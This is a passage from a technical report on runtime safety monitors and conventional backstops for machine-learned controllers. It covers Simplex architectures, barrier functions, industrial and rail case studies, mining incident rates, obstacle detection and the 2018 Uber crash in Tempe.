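| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the smaller *α*, braking starts 3 metres away and builds up gently, while with the larger one the network keeps full speed until 1.4 metres, which is close to the abrupt takeover of Simplex. The inequality is written for a filter that acts continuously. A real filter works in cycles, so its designer has to add the distance covered in one cycle, as in the switching rule.

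The cart's filter takes one line of arithmetic, but for most machines the filter has to solve an optimization problem in every cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties. For some machines, nobody can guarantee that the computer will find a solution in time. Constraints can conflict so that no command satisfies all of them, and near the boundary small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is also an open problem, which some researchers now tackle with machine learning. If a supervision function used a learned barrier, the safety case would have to include that learned component.

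Jäger and colleagues also discuss blending, in which the machine follows a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. The average can be worse than either command. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the backup steers right, the average may send the vehicle straight into the post.

Barrier functions can also determine when to switch to a backup controller. TR 5469 recommends this use because a filter keeps a machine out of the unsafe region but does not bring it back to a safer state, as a conventional stabilizing controller does. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automatically derives the switching rule for a Simplex system from a proof that the backup is safe, and the rule needs little computing time. Given the trouble with optimization under a deadline, this combination looks easier to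 certify than a filter for most industrial machines.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both methods have mathematical proofs, but these assume that the monitor measures the state correctly, that its model of the machine is accurate, that disturbances stay within known bounds and that the backup always works. The example of the cart moving at 2 metres a second shows how much each assumption matters.

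Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.3 metres too high. The monitor triggers the brakes when its reading falls below 1.2 metres, but by then the true gap is less than 0.9 metres, and the cart hits the wall at at least 0.6 metres per second. The monitor can't detect the error from its own data, so it needs a second sensor to check the first.

An inaccurate model can be worse. If oil on the floor halves the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 2 metres to stop and hits the wall at over 1.2 metres per second. An engineer can design for the oily floor, but then the brakes will take over 2.2 metres from the wall even when the floor is dry. Much of the conservatism in supervision functions comes from choices like this one.

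Disturbances need a similar allowance. If another cart bumps this one from behind just as it starts to brake and adds 0.5 metres a second, the stopping distance grows to 1.56 metres, which is more than the gap. Switching at about 1.8 metres would cover one such bump. No margin covers every possible bump, so someone has to specify the worst one to allow for, which is much easier in a warehouse where the operator chooses the other vehicles.

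If the brakes fail, the cart hits the wall at full speed regardless of the rest of the calculation, so the backup has to meet the same reliability targets as any other safety function. It also has to work after whatever the learned controller did beforehand. A network that drives the cart fast toward the wall on every trip heats and wears the brakes, so the cart decelerates less strongly than the switching rule assumes.

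Even if all four assumptions hold, the cart's monitor measures only the distance to a wall, so it would not protect someone who stepped in from the side at the last moment.

### Experiments on a pendulum and a delivery robot

Besides the rover, Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep balanced upright. A small neural network trained in simulation balanced the rod, with a standard linear controller as the backup. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid and calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and handed back control only when it fell below 0.1, so that the two controllers would not alternate rapidly.

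When somebody gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and rebalanced it. This shows that the backup can work, but not how often it was needed. Because of timing and computing limits, the researchers left out the prediction step, so their monitor reacted only to the current state. They acknowledge that one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. They never saw this happen, probably because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set.

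Jäger and colleagues provide much better numbers, from a two-wheel-drive robot intended for parcel delivery. For safety, the robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The backup was a simple path-following controller with two settings, a slow one that could recover from a larger set of states and a fast one that returned to the path sooner. The monitor ran every 0.05 seconds.

The first tests used a simulation with the same equations as the safety proof. In each of 4,000 runs, a deliberate fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the monitor looked only one cycle ahead. Later tests used a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the real robot on circular tracks, again with deliberate steering faults. The table combines the results for all the backup settings and tracks.

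| How far ahead the monitor looked | Worst deviation, realistic simulation (m) | Worst deviation, real robot (m) | Takeovers, real robot | Breaches of the 1 m limit, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle (0.05 s) | 3.28 | 11.44 | 48 | 27 |
| 5 cycles (0.25 s) | 1.22 | 2.31 | 58 | 36 |
| 10 cycles (0.5 s) | 0.89 | 1.11 | 129 | 3 |
| 15 cycles (0.75 s) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 70 | 0 |

With a one-cycle look-ahead, the design that had been proven safe let the real robot stray more than 11 metres. The proof was correct, but its equations left out wheel slip and the time motors take to respond. The longer look-ahead fixed this in practice by making the backup take over earlier. However, the researchers chose its length by trial and error, so the evidence for the final design comes from the tests rather than the proof. They suggest including wheel slip and motor delays in future safety calculations.

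All three breaches at a look-ahead of ten cycles occurred when the backup could use both settings. In simulation, having both had let the main controller stray slightly further before a takeover and had still given a fast recovery. On the real robot, the breaches occurred when the monitor went straight to the fast setting. With either setting alone, the robot stayed within the limit at the same look-ahead, which is a good reason to keep the backup simple.

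In the last test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver drove the robot around an urban track three times, with no deliberate faults. The monitor looked 12 cycles ahead. The backup took over three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, not counting brief takeovers at the start and finish, which the researchers attribute to jumps in the planned path. The largest deviation was 0.41 metres. The backup therefore reduced performance by making the robot drive more slowly and cautiously for about a second per lap.

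These results are encouraging for such a simple backup, but three laps are too few to support the researchers' statement that the framework "guarantees physical safety". They had not tested the 12-cycle setting with faults on the circular tracks, where ten cycles had failed and 15 had worked. One takeover per lap also puts the supervision function in high-demand mode, so a commercial version would need a PFH for the monitor, the backup and the sensors. The monitor's speed should not be an obstacle, since over 81,749 cycles it took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, out of the 50 available.

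### Data centres

The best-documented industrial case is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and human operators checked and applied them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent of cooling energy. The operators found it laborious to apply the recommendations by hand, and by August 2018 the system was controlling cooling directly at several sites.

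*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, its neural networks receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that break limits set by the operators and sends the best remaining ones to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can also switch the AI off at any time, and the site's conventional control rules then take over without a sudden jump in settings.

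Fixed limits suit this process because temperatures in a large building change slowly compared with the position of a moving machine. The local check and the conventional rules are full backstops because neither relies on the networks. Another listed safeguard does rely on them, since the AI estimates its own confidence in each action and drops those with low confidence. However, TR 5469 warns that learned classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

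The energy saving, measured against the sites' past performance, grew from 12 per cent when autonomous control began to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao say that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range and gave up some savings for safety. The earlier figure of 40 per cent suggests that they gave up about ten percentage points, but this is not a measurement, because the two figures may come from different sites and baselines. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but do not say how often the local check rejected a command or the neutral state was needed. In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported trials of a related controller at two commercial facilities, with savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

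### A chemical plant and a fighter aircraft

In early 2022 the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical manufacturer JSR let a reinforcement learning program run a distillation column for 35 days. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, here on a plant simulator. The program adjusted valves that experienced operators had set by hand because conventional automatic control was inadequate. It had to keep the liquid level and the product quality steady while using as much waste heat as possible. In March 2023 Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, announced that they would adopt the program permanently after nearly a year of use. They reported that the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control.

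A distillation column's conventional backstop is normally a set of pressure relief valves and independent shutdown trips, which act regardless of who or what sets the other valves. Using a learned controller is no reason to remove them. The published results cover energy and product quality, but not how often the program came close to a trip. A year of steady production is good evidence that the program can do the job, but much weaker evidence about rare dangerous errors. Even if no such error occurred in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

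The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, is a harder case because it has no safe state in the air. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022 in a DARPA programme, and in September 2023 one flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, its flight computers disengage the experimental controller and return control to the ordinary flight control system and a safety pilot on board. This is close to Simplex, except that a person is part of the backup.

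DARPA reported in April 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The following month the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft while AI was controlling it. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a takeover, that would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one flight in seven needs one. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of the flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. The flights took place in military test airspace, where the Air Force decides which other aircraft may enter.

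## Controlling who and what enters the site

The Air Force could keep airliners out of the airspace used for the X-62A's practice dogfights, so the aircraft needed no device for avoiding them. Factories, mines and railways can also control who and what enters. Much of a backstop's coverage, the share of dangerous situations it can catch, therefore comes from the site rather than the device.

A laser scanner on a warehouse robot detects the legs of an adult who walks in front of it. It gives little protection to a child who climbs onto the back of the robot, or to a cyclist who comes round a corner at 6 metres a second. The warehouse does not need a better scanner, because it keeps children and cyclists out. If the owner sends the same robot through a shopping centre, the scanner will work as well as before but protect against a much smaller share of the hazards.

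| Site measure | What it takes off the hazard list | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Fences and badge-controlled doors | Children, visitors, animals, outside vehicles | Someone props a door open |
| Training | People who run, ride on machines or reach into them | A contractor starts work without it |
| Marked routes | Encounters in unexpected places | The layout changes but the markings do not |
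| Speed limits | Stops longer than the sensor's range | Someone raises the limit to meet a deadline |

A badge rule has no specified probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), as a safety scanner does. If a door is left open for an hour, the site is exposed for that hour to the hazards the door kept out, whatever the safety integrity level (SIL) of the device on the robot.

### Warehouses

ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include many of the robots that carry pallets around warehouses. In its summary of the current edition, ISO (2023) notes that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and an annex specifies how to prepare the zone. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, the brakes should come on when a truck loses power or control of its speed or steering, and should be able to stop the truck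 within the distance at which it can detect people.

Suppose a truck takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only 0.8 metres from 1 metre per second. The safety controller therefore measures the speed with its own wheel sensors and switches the scanner to a longer detection field as the truck speeds up.

An oily floor is as dangerous here as it was for the cart in the aisle. If it halves the braking and the field still ends at 2.6 metres, the truck will hit a stationary person at 1.4 metres a second, even though the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes all work. Cleaning the floor or lowering the speed limit in that aisle would prevent the collision.

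The operator also has to leave enough clearance beside the route, or mark the narrow places and slow the trucks there, because a scanner that covers the path ahead may not protect someone caught between the side of a truck and a rack. Where neither is practical, the operator can fence off the area and let people in only after the trucks have stopped.

These rules largely end at the site boundary. A draft of the ISO standard gives no requirements for the additional hazards of trucks in public zones or on public roads. A company that sends its warehouse robot across the street to a second building has to address those hazards by other means.

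### Mines

A loaded haul truck in an open-pit mine can weigh several hundred tonnes, and it needs far more room to stop than a warehouse robot. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), usually cited as ISO 17757, covers driverless machines and the systems and infrastructure around them. Mines set aside an area for driverless trucks and close it to other traffic. Human-driven vehicles that have to enter, such as water carts that keep down the dust, carry transponders that report their positions.

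Transponders work in dust and around corners, where cameras and lasers may not. They can't detect a vehicle or pedestrian that isn't carrying one, so a site that relies on them has to control its entrances.

Safety also depends on drivers knowing where the driverless trucks will go. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator had sent the truck round a turning loop to position it under an excavator. The loop was in the control system, but nobody had marked its junction on the ground or told drivers about it. The water cart was coming the other way as the truck was about to turn right. The cart had a system for monitoring the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was heading. The truck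 detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

Better sensors would not have been an easy remedy. If the truck takes one second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 42 metres to stop. An oncoming vehicle holding the truck's initial speed covers another 73 metres in that time, so the truck would have to start reacting when the vehicle was 115 metres away. At that distance, the vehicle may still look as if it will pass safely on its own side of the road. WorkSafe WA instead lists inadequate change management for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. A signpost at the junction and a radio message would have addressed that directly.

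Other failures involve no conflict with a human driver and can occur in conditions that access control cannot prevent, such as heavy rain. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* reports a collision at a site that had switched entirely to autonomous vehicles in November 2017. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that the state regulator called it critical to verify local conditions, in a statement that also covered a slow-speed collision between driverless trucks at another company, Fortescue.

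Stopping a machine can give people a reason to enter the site. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes a case in which a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped as designed. The mine sent two operators to recover them by hand. As the operators tried to board, the trucks unexpectedly drove forward. Stopping was a safe response to the loss of communications, but safe boarding also required a way to prevent the trucks from restarting, such as a lockout that each operator could apply before approaching.

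### Incident rates in mines

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) is one of the few comparisons that includes exposure. It covers 998 safety-related incidents involving haul trucks at a mine in Western Australia. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11 per cent fewer. This is weak evidence of an improvement. Even if the incidents were split evenly between the two groups, which would give the most precise comparison, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time.

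The causes differed more clearly. The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks instead of eliminating them.

Other figures are much more favourable. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an analysis of haul-truck incidents at Jimblebar, which found that the overall incident rate fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. A BHP executive told investors that Jimblebar had 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than the company's non-autonomous mines, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. The first figure compares different periods and the second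 compares different mines, so both may also reflect other differences, such as road design or reporting habits.

The truck maker Caterpillar claims a longer record, with no lost-time injury in 90 million miles of driverless haulage, according to OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025), an article on a trade site. If that is true, the rate would be below one such injury in 30 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence. But a driverless truck has no driver to injure and works in an area with few other people, so it might often stray from its route without injuring anyone.

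None of these records can isolate the effect of the backstop. When a mine introduces driverless trucks, it removes the drivers, closes the area to other traffic, fits transponders and changes the roads at about the same time. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* identifies interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians as leading factors in the incidents with the greatest potential for harm. Reducing those interactions could therefore explain much of an improvement even if the trucks' safety functions contributed little. Separating the effects would require at least a log of every demand on those functions, including the successful stops that incident counts leave out, and an estimate of what would have happened without the functions.

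### Metros

Railways are the closest comparison between controlled and open environments, because similar trains run in both. A driverless metro runs in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. At many stations, doors along the platform edge open only when a train has stopped behind them.

Conventional *train protection* lets each train travel only up to a certain point and calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before that point. If the train goes faster, the emergency brakes come on. A learned controller could drive the train to save energy or make up lost time. Even if it drove badly, train protection would keep it from hitting the train ahead.

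Nuremberg's driverless metro lines have no platform doors. Sensors monitor the track beside the platform and stop approaching trains if someone falls onto it. The sensors do not need machine learning, because they cover a short, fixed stretch of track where only trains belong. Like a light curtain, they can respond to any object without recognizing it.

Driverless metros have operated successfully around the world for more than ten years, but only in controlled, closed environments, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, a project report from the train maker Siemens Mobility. Their statement shows that driverless operation in closed environments is established, but they give no incident counts or train-kilometres, and so no accident rate to compare with that of the mines.

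Accidents can happen on closed tracks even when nobody breaches the site's boundary. In June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction after a wire broke. The automatic systems failed to stop the train, which had started close to the end of the track, and it hit the buffer, injuring more than a dozen passengers.

Remoteness can limit the consequences when other protection fails. A driverless ore train belonging to the mining company Rio Tinto hit stationary wagons about 80 kilometres outside Karratha, in Western Australia, and derailed. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, but MQ World reported that nobody was nearby. The absence of injuries therefore owes more to the location than to conventional protection, which is meant to prevent collisions between trains. The early report does not explain why it failed to prevent this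 one.

### What changes on a main line

On an ordinary main line, cars use level crossings, people trespass, and trees and rocks fall onto the track. Train protection still keeps trains apart, but it does not detect a person or a fallen tree. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), written for the testing company TÜV Rheinland, explains that detecting such obstacles has always been the driver's job. Röhrig knows of no obstacle detection system that completely takes over this job.

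The distances make the task difficult. The table assumes a two-second reaction time and braking at 1 metre per second squared.

| Train speed (km/h) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 84 |
| 80 | 291 |
| 120 | 622 |
| 160 | 1,077 |

At 600 metres, a person half a metre wide spans about a twentieth of a degree of the sensor's view. A laser scanner with beams a tenth of a degree apart could miss the person, because its beams would be about a metre apart there. The system also has to work out which track an object is on. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which deals with driverless freight trains, notes this as a difference from detection on roads. The train should not stop for a worker standing safely beside the line, but it might have to stop for one a few metres from that spot. The rule used on the Nuremberg platforms, to stop for any object,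 would halt traffic on most main lines.

### The safe.trAIn project

Germany's safe.trAIn project tried to solve this problem with machine learning. It aimed to develop a method for showing that learned obstacle detection on a driverless regional train was safe. Siemens led the project, which had 17 partners and a planned budget of about €23 million, according to RailTarget's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project*. It began in January 2022 and was due to end in December 2024, but missing test data delayed its end until March 2025, as Röhrig reports. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper from the project, described safety assurance for driverless trains in complex situations on unrestricted railways as "still unsolved in general".

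The partners built a prototype and tested it largely in a simulated environment. It had to detect people on the track, to protect them, and large obstacles that could endanger passengers. Zeller (2025), a Siemens engineer, describes its structure in the keynote *safe.trAIn*. Cameras and laser sensors fed several detectors, some learned and some conventional, and another component combined their results. A separate detector found the track, while satellite positioning and a digital map located the train. Monitors checked the system during operation.

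The safety target was to match a human driver overall, which the project translated into a PFD of 1 per cent, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so Zeller treats each obstacle as a demand and each missed one as a failure. In this design the learned component is inside the safety function, and there is no longer a conventional backstop for a person on the track.

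Common causes of failure limit the benefit of combining detectors, as they do with paired valves. Two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of obstacles would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were unrelated. If fog hid 3 per cent of obstacles from both, the pair could not meet the target however well it performed in clear weather. The benefit of redundancy in the freight-train assessment also depends on statistical independence between the channels. Using different sensors and combining learned and conventional detectors makes independence more plausible, but it still has to be demonstrated.

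Testing with about 300 independent obstacles without a miss would be enough to demonstrate the 1 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence, which looks feasible. It is harder to make those obstacles represent what trains meet in service, including people lying down, unusual loads and bad light.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the project listed 22 AI-specific concerns for its safety argument, such as inaccurate labels in the training data, and looked for evidence to resolve each one. It found suitable methods for most, but could not show that simulated data were close enough to real data, or that the detector was reliable in rare situations. It did not address the concerns about uncertainty, and it had not applied existing methods for noticing when conditions on the line drift from the training data. These gaps bear on whether 300 test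 obstacles would be representative.

In one experiment, researchers tested whether a detector network's "obstacle" category responded to the ideas of a vehicle and a human on the rails. The two ideas received identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was responding to something the scenes had in common. If that was the rails or the background, the detector's good test results might not carry over to other places.

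The project's assessors were cautious. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* concludes that the system did not yet reach the required detection range of 600 metres, and that the safety evidence was less mature than for conventional software. TÜV NORD considered the approach suitable in principle but wanted more thorough proof that the measures worked. Röhrig adds that EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend machine learning at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Manufacturers can still use it with a specific justification, but must show in each case that their measures are effective enough for the SIL. safe.trAIn produced a method and a prototype, but not a system ready for passenger service. It had never aimed for a complete safety case.

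### Main-line trials in 2026

Another German project, AutomatedTrain, ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million in federal funding, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's trade-fair handbook *AutomatedTrain* (2026). It began with the easier task of having a train drive itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre. The Siemens train travelled at up to 40 kilometres an hour and could brake for obstacles. The project also tested obstacle detection on a suburban train in Stuttgart, but only in *shadow mode*, in which the system observes real journeys without controlling the train.

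Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain System Components* describes the intended use as trips without passengers. With nobody on board, hitting a fallen tree would mainly cause material damage. A speed limit reduces the stopping distance from over 600 metres at 120 kilometres an hour to about 84 metres. Like zones and speed limits for a warehouse robot, these restrictions narrow the task enough that the available sensors may be able to handle it.

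The AutomatedTrain project's driverless runs took place at Siemens' own test centre, where the company controls access, and the detector that ran on the public network had no control over the train. The trials therefore support a narrower claim than that of Marc Ludwig, head of Siemens' rail infrastructure business, who says in Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible. Siemens refers to approval of such technology as a later step.

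Copenhagen plans to go further with its suburban S-bane. Railway News' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026) reports an order for 226 driverless trains, with deliveries from 2032 and full driverless operation targeted for 2033. The S-bane has its own tracks without level crossings, so it is already much closer to a metro than a German regional line is, although the article calls it an open rail system.

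## Detecting hazards on public roads

A light curtain guarding the opening to a robot arm only has to detect that something has broken a beam, because nobody should be in the opening while the arm has power. On a city street, people walk, wait and turn round within a few metres of moving cars, nearly always without danger. A safety function that protects them has to distinguish a pedestrian who is about to step into the road from one who is waiting for a bus.

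Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a street used the distance calculation from factories. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 2.5 seconds to stop. A pedestrian moving at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed that factories assume, covers 4 metres in that time. To be sure of never hitting someone who walks into the road, the car would have to brake for anybody within 4 metres of its path. On many streets that includes everyone on the pavement, so the car would hardly ever reach 50 kilometres an hour.

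To drive at normal speeds, the car must predict how nearby objects will move, which depends on what they are. A lamp post and a child can stand equally close to the kerb, but only the child might run after a ball. Engineers have found no practical way to write rules for recognizing objects in camera images, so they use neural networks. They cannot verify most such networks under the existing standards, and Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial.

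A conventional checker gives little protection against perception errors if it relies on the same networks as the controller. Suppose a short, verified program compares the car's planned path with a list of nearby objects and brakes if they overlap. It will brake for a pedestrian on the list who is in the car's path, but not for one the network left off. For this kind of error, the fraction *s* of controller errors that also disable the safety function is close to one. The safe-distance rules that some developers use to check automated driving have the same weakness.

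### Radar and lidar without machine learning

A checker can avoid this problem by using its own sensors to detect any solid object in the path, without identifying what the object is. Radar measures distance and relative speed directly, and it works in the dark. It easily detects a car ahead that is slowing down, because that car moves differently from the road around it.

Stationary hazards are harder for radar to identify than moving ones because a broken-down truck, a steel plate in the road and an overhead sign all approach a moving car at the same speed. Many automotive radars also measure height poorly, so a sign above the road can look like a vehicle on it. Designers can make the system ignore stationary reflections until a camera confirms them, but the radar then no longer provides independent protection against hitting a stopped truck.

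Lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, gives a much better picture of an object's shape. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed a lidar method that uses no training data. A rotating lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams. On a flat road, a line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is almost level. If the upper beam hits the back of a car, the line turns sharply upwards. The algorithm treats a change of more than 10 degrees in the line's angle as the start of an obstacle.

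Engineers can use the angles of the beams and the height of the sensor to calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a neural network. For the roof-mounted lidar in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, the minimum height was less than half a metre at every distance up to the sensor's range of 75 metres. At 75 metres, the object must also be at least about 17 centimetres wide.

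The calculation also shows the method's limits. At least one beam must land on the road in front of the object, and this lidar's nearest beam lands 6.7 metres away, so detecting closer objects requires other sensors. Haze and fog weaken the beams. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze reduces the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, this lidar would have less than a metre of useful range beyond its nearest beam, and in dense fog it would have none.

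Overhead signs are less of a problem for lidar than for radar, because lidar measures height. The safety function only has to check whether the car fits underneath. It can still get this wrong where the road rises towards a low bridge.

### The cost of false stops

A safety function that never misses an obstacle can still stop the car unnecessarily, for instance when a plastic bag drifts across the road. Suppose it makes one false stop every 10,000 kilometres and one necessary stop every 500,000 kilometres. It then makes 50 false stops for each necessary one.

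Limiting false stops to even one in 10,000 kilometres is hard. At an average of 50 kilometres an hour, a car takes 200 hours to cover that distance. A function that decides ten times a second whether to brake makes 7.2 million decisions in that time, and only one of them can be a false alarm.

After a false stop, the driver behind may not react in time. The table is based on the assumption that this happens in 2 per cent of false stops.

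| Distance between false stops (km) | False stops per needed stop | Rear-end collisions per needed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the function causes one collision for each one it prevents. It may still be worth having in town, where the collision it prevents could kill a pedestrian and the one it causes might only dent a bumper. On a motorway, where a rear-end collision can kill, it could do more harm than good.

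In a factory, 50 false stops for each useful one would be expensive, but they wouldn't cause rear-end collisions, as false braking on a road can. At ten minutes for each restart, they would halt production for a little over eight hours. The designer can therefore let the light curtain stop the robot arm whenever there is any doubt, as long as the stops don't become so frequent that workers bypass it.

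The designer of a safety function for public roads has to trade false stops against missed ones. Raising the braking threshold, requiring a second sensor to detect the hazard too, or waiting briefly to confirm it will reduce false stops, but will also delay or prevent some necessary ones. A vehicle moving at 72 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres during a one-second delay.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

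On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's experimental system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, at about 72 kilometres an hour, with an operator on board to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
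|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
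| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman from roughly 110 metres away, nearly four times the distance the car needed to stop under the hardest braking Uber allowed. But the software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road and treated her as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane.

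The system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it did not brake. To keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently, Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for hazards that required extreme braking. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but the operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. After the pause, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour.

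If the brakes had reached Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the system recognized the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 28 kilometres an hour. The woman would also have had about 0.4 seconds longer to get clear. This simple estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force, but it shows how much a measure against false stops can increase the danger in a real emergency.

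Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which used a radar and a camera and switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for prioritizing their commands. Both are problems of separation. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber solved both after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to assign priorities, so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

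Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The car braked in every variation, starting about 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. It missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

These results are probably optimistic. The manufacturer was simulating its own product, and it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also states that the system could slow the car by at most 45 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian. From a starting speed of about 70, that would leave an impact speed of about 25, rather than under 16. Even slowing to 25 would have greatly improved her chances of survival.

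The crash is therefore good evidence that a simple, separate function can help on a public road when a complex one fails. Volvo's braking system only had to detect that the woman was about to be in front of the car, not predict her longer-term path. The crash is weaker evidence for conventional safety functions, because the Volvo system had to classify her as a pedestrian. NTSB does not describe how it did so, but carmakers commonly use trained classifiers for this. The Volvo system's main advantage over Uber's software may have been that it was independent, rather than that it didn't use machine learning.

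Uber had some reason to fear false stops. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But NTSB does not attribute any of them to a false stop, and without a comparison with human drivers on the same roads, the figures are weak evidence that false stops were a problem. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour on a 1.6-kilometre loop, which is a poor test for false alarms that should happen less than once in 10,000 kilometres.

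### Automatic emergency braking

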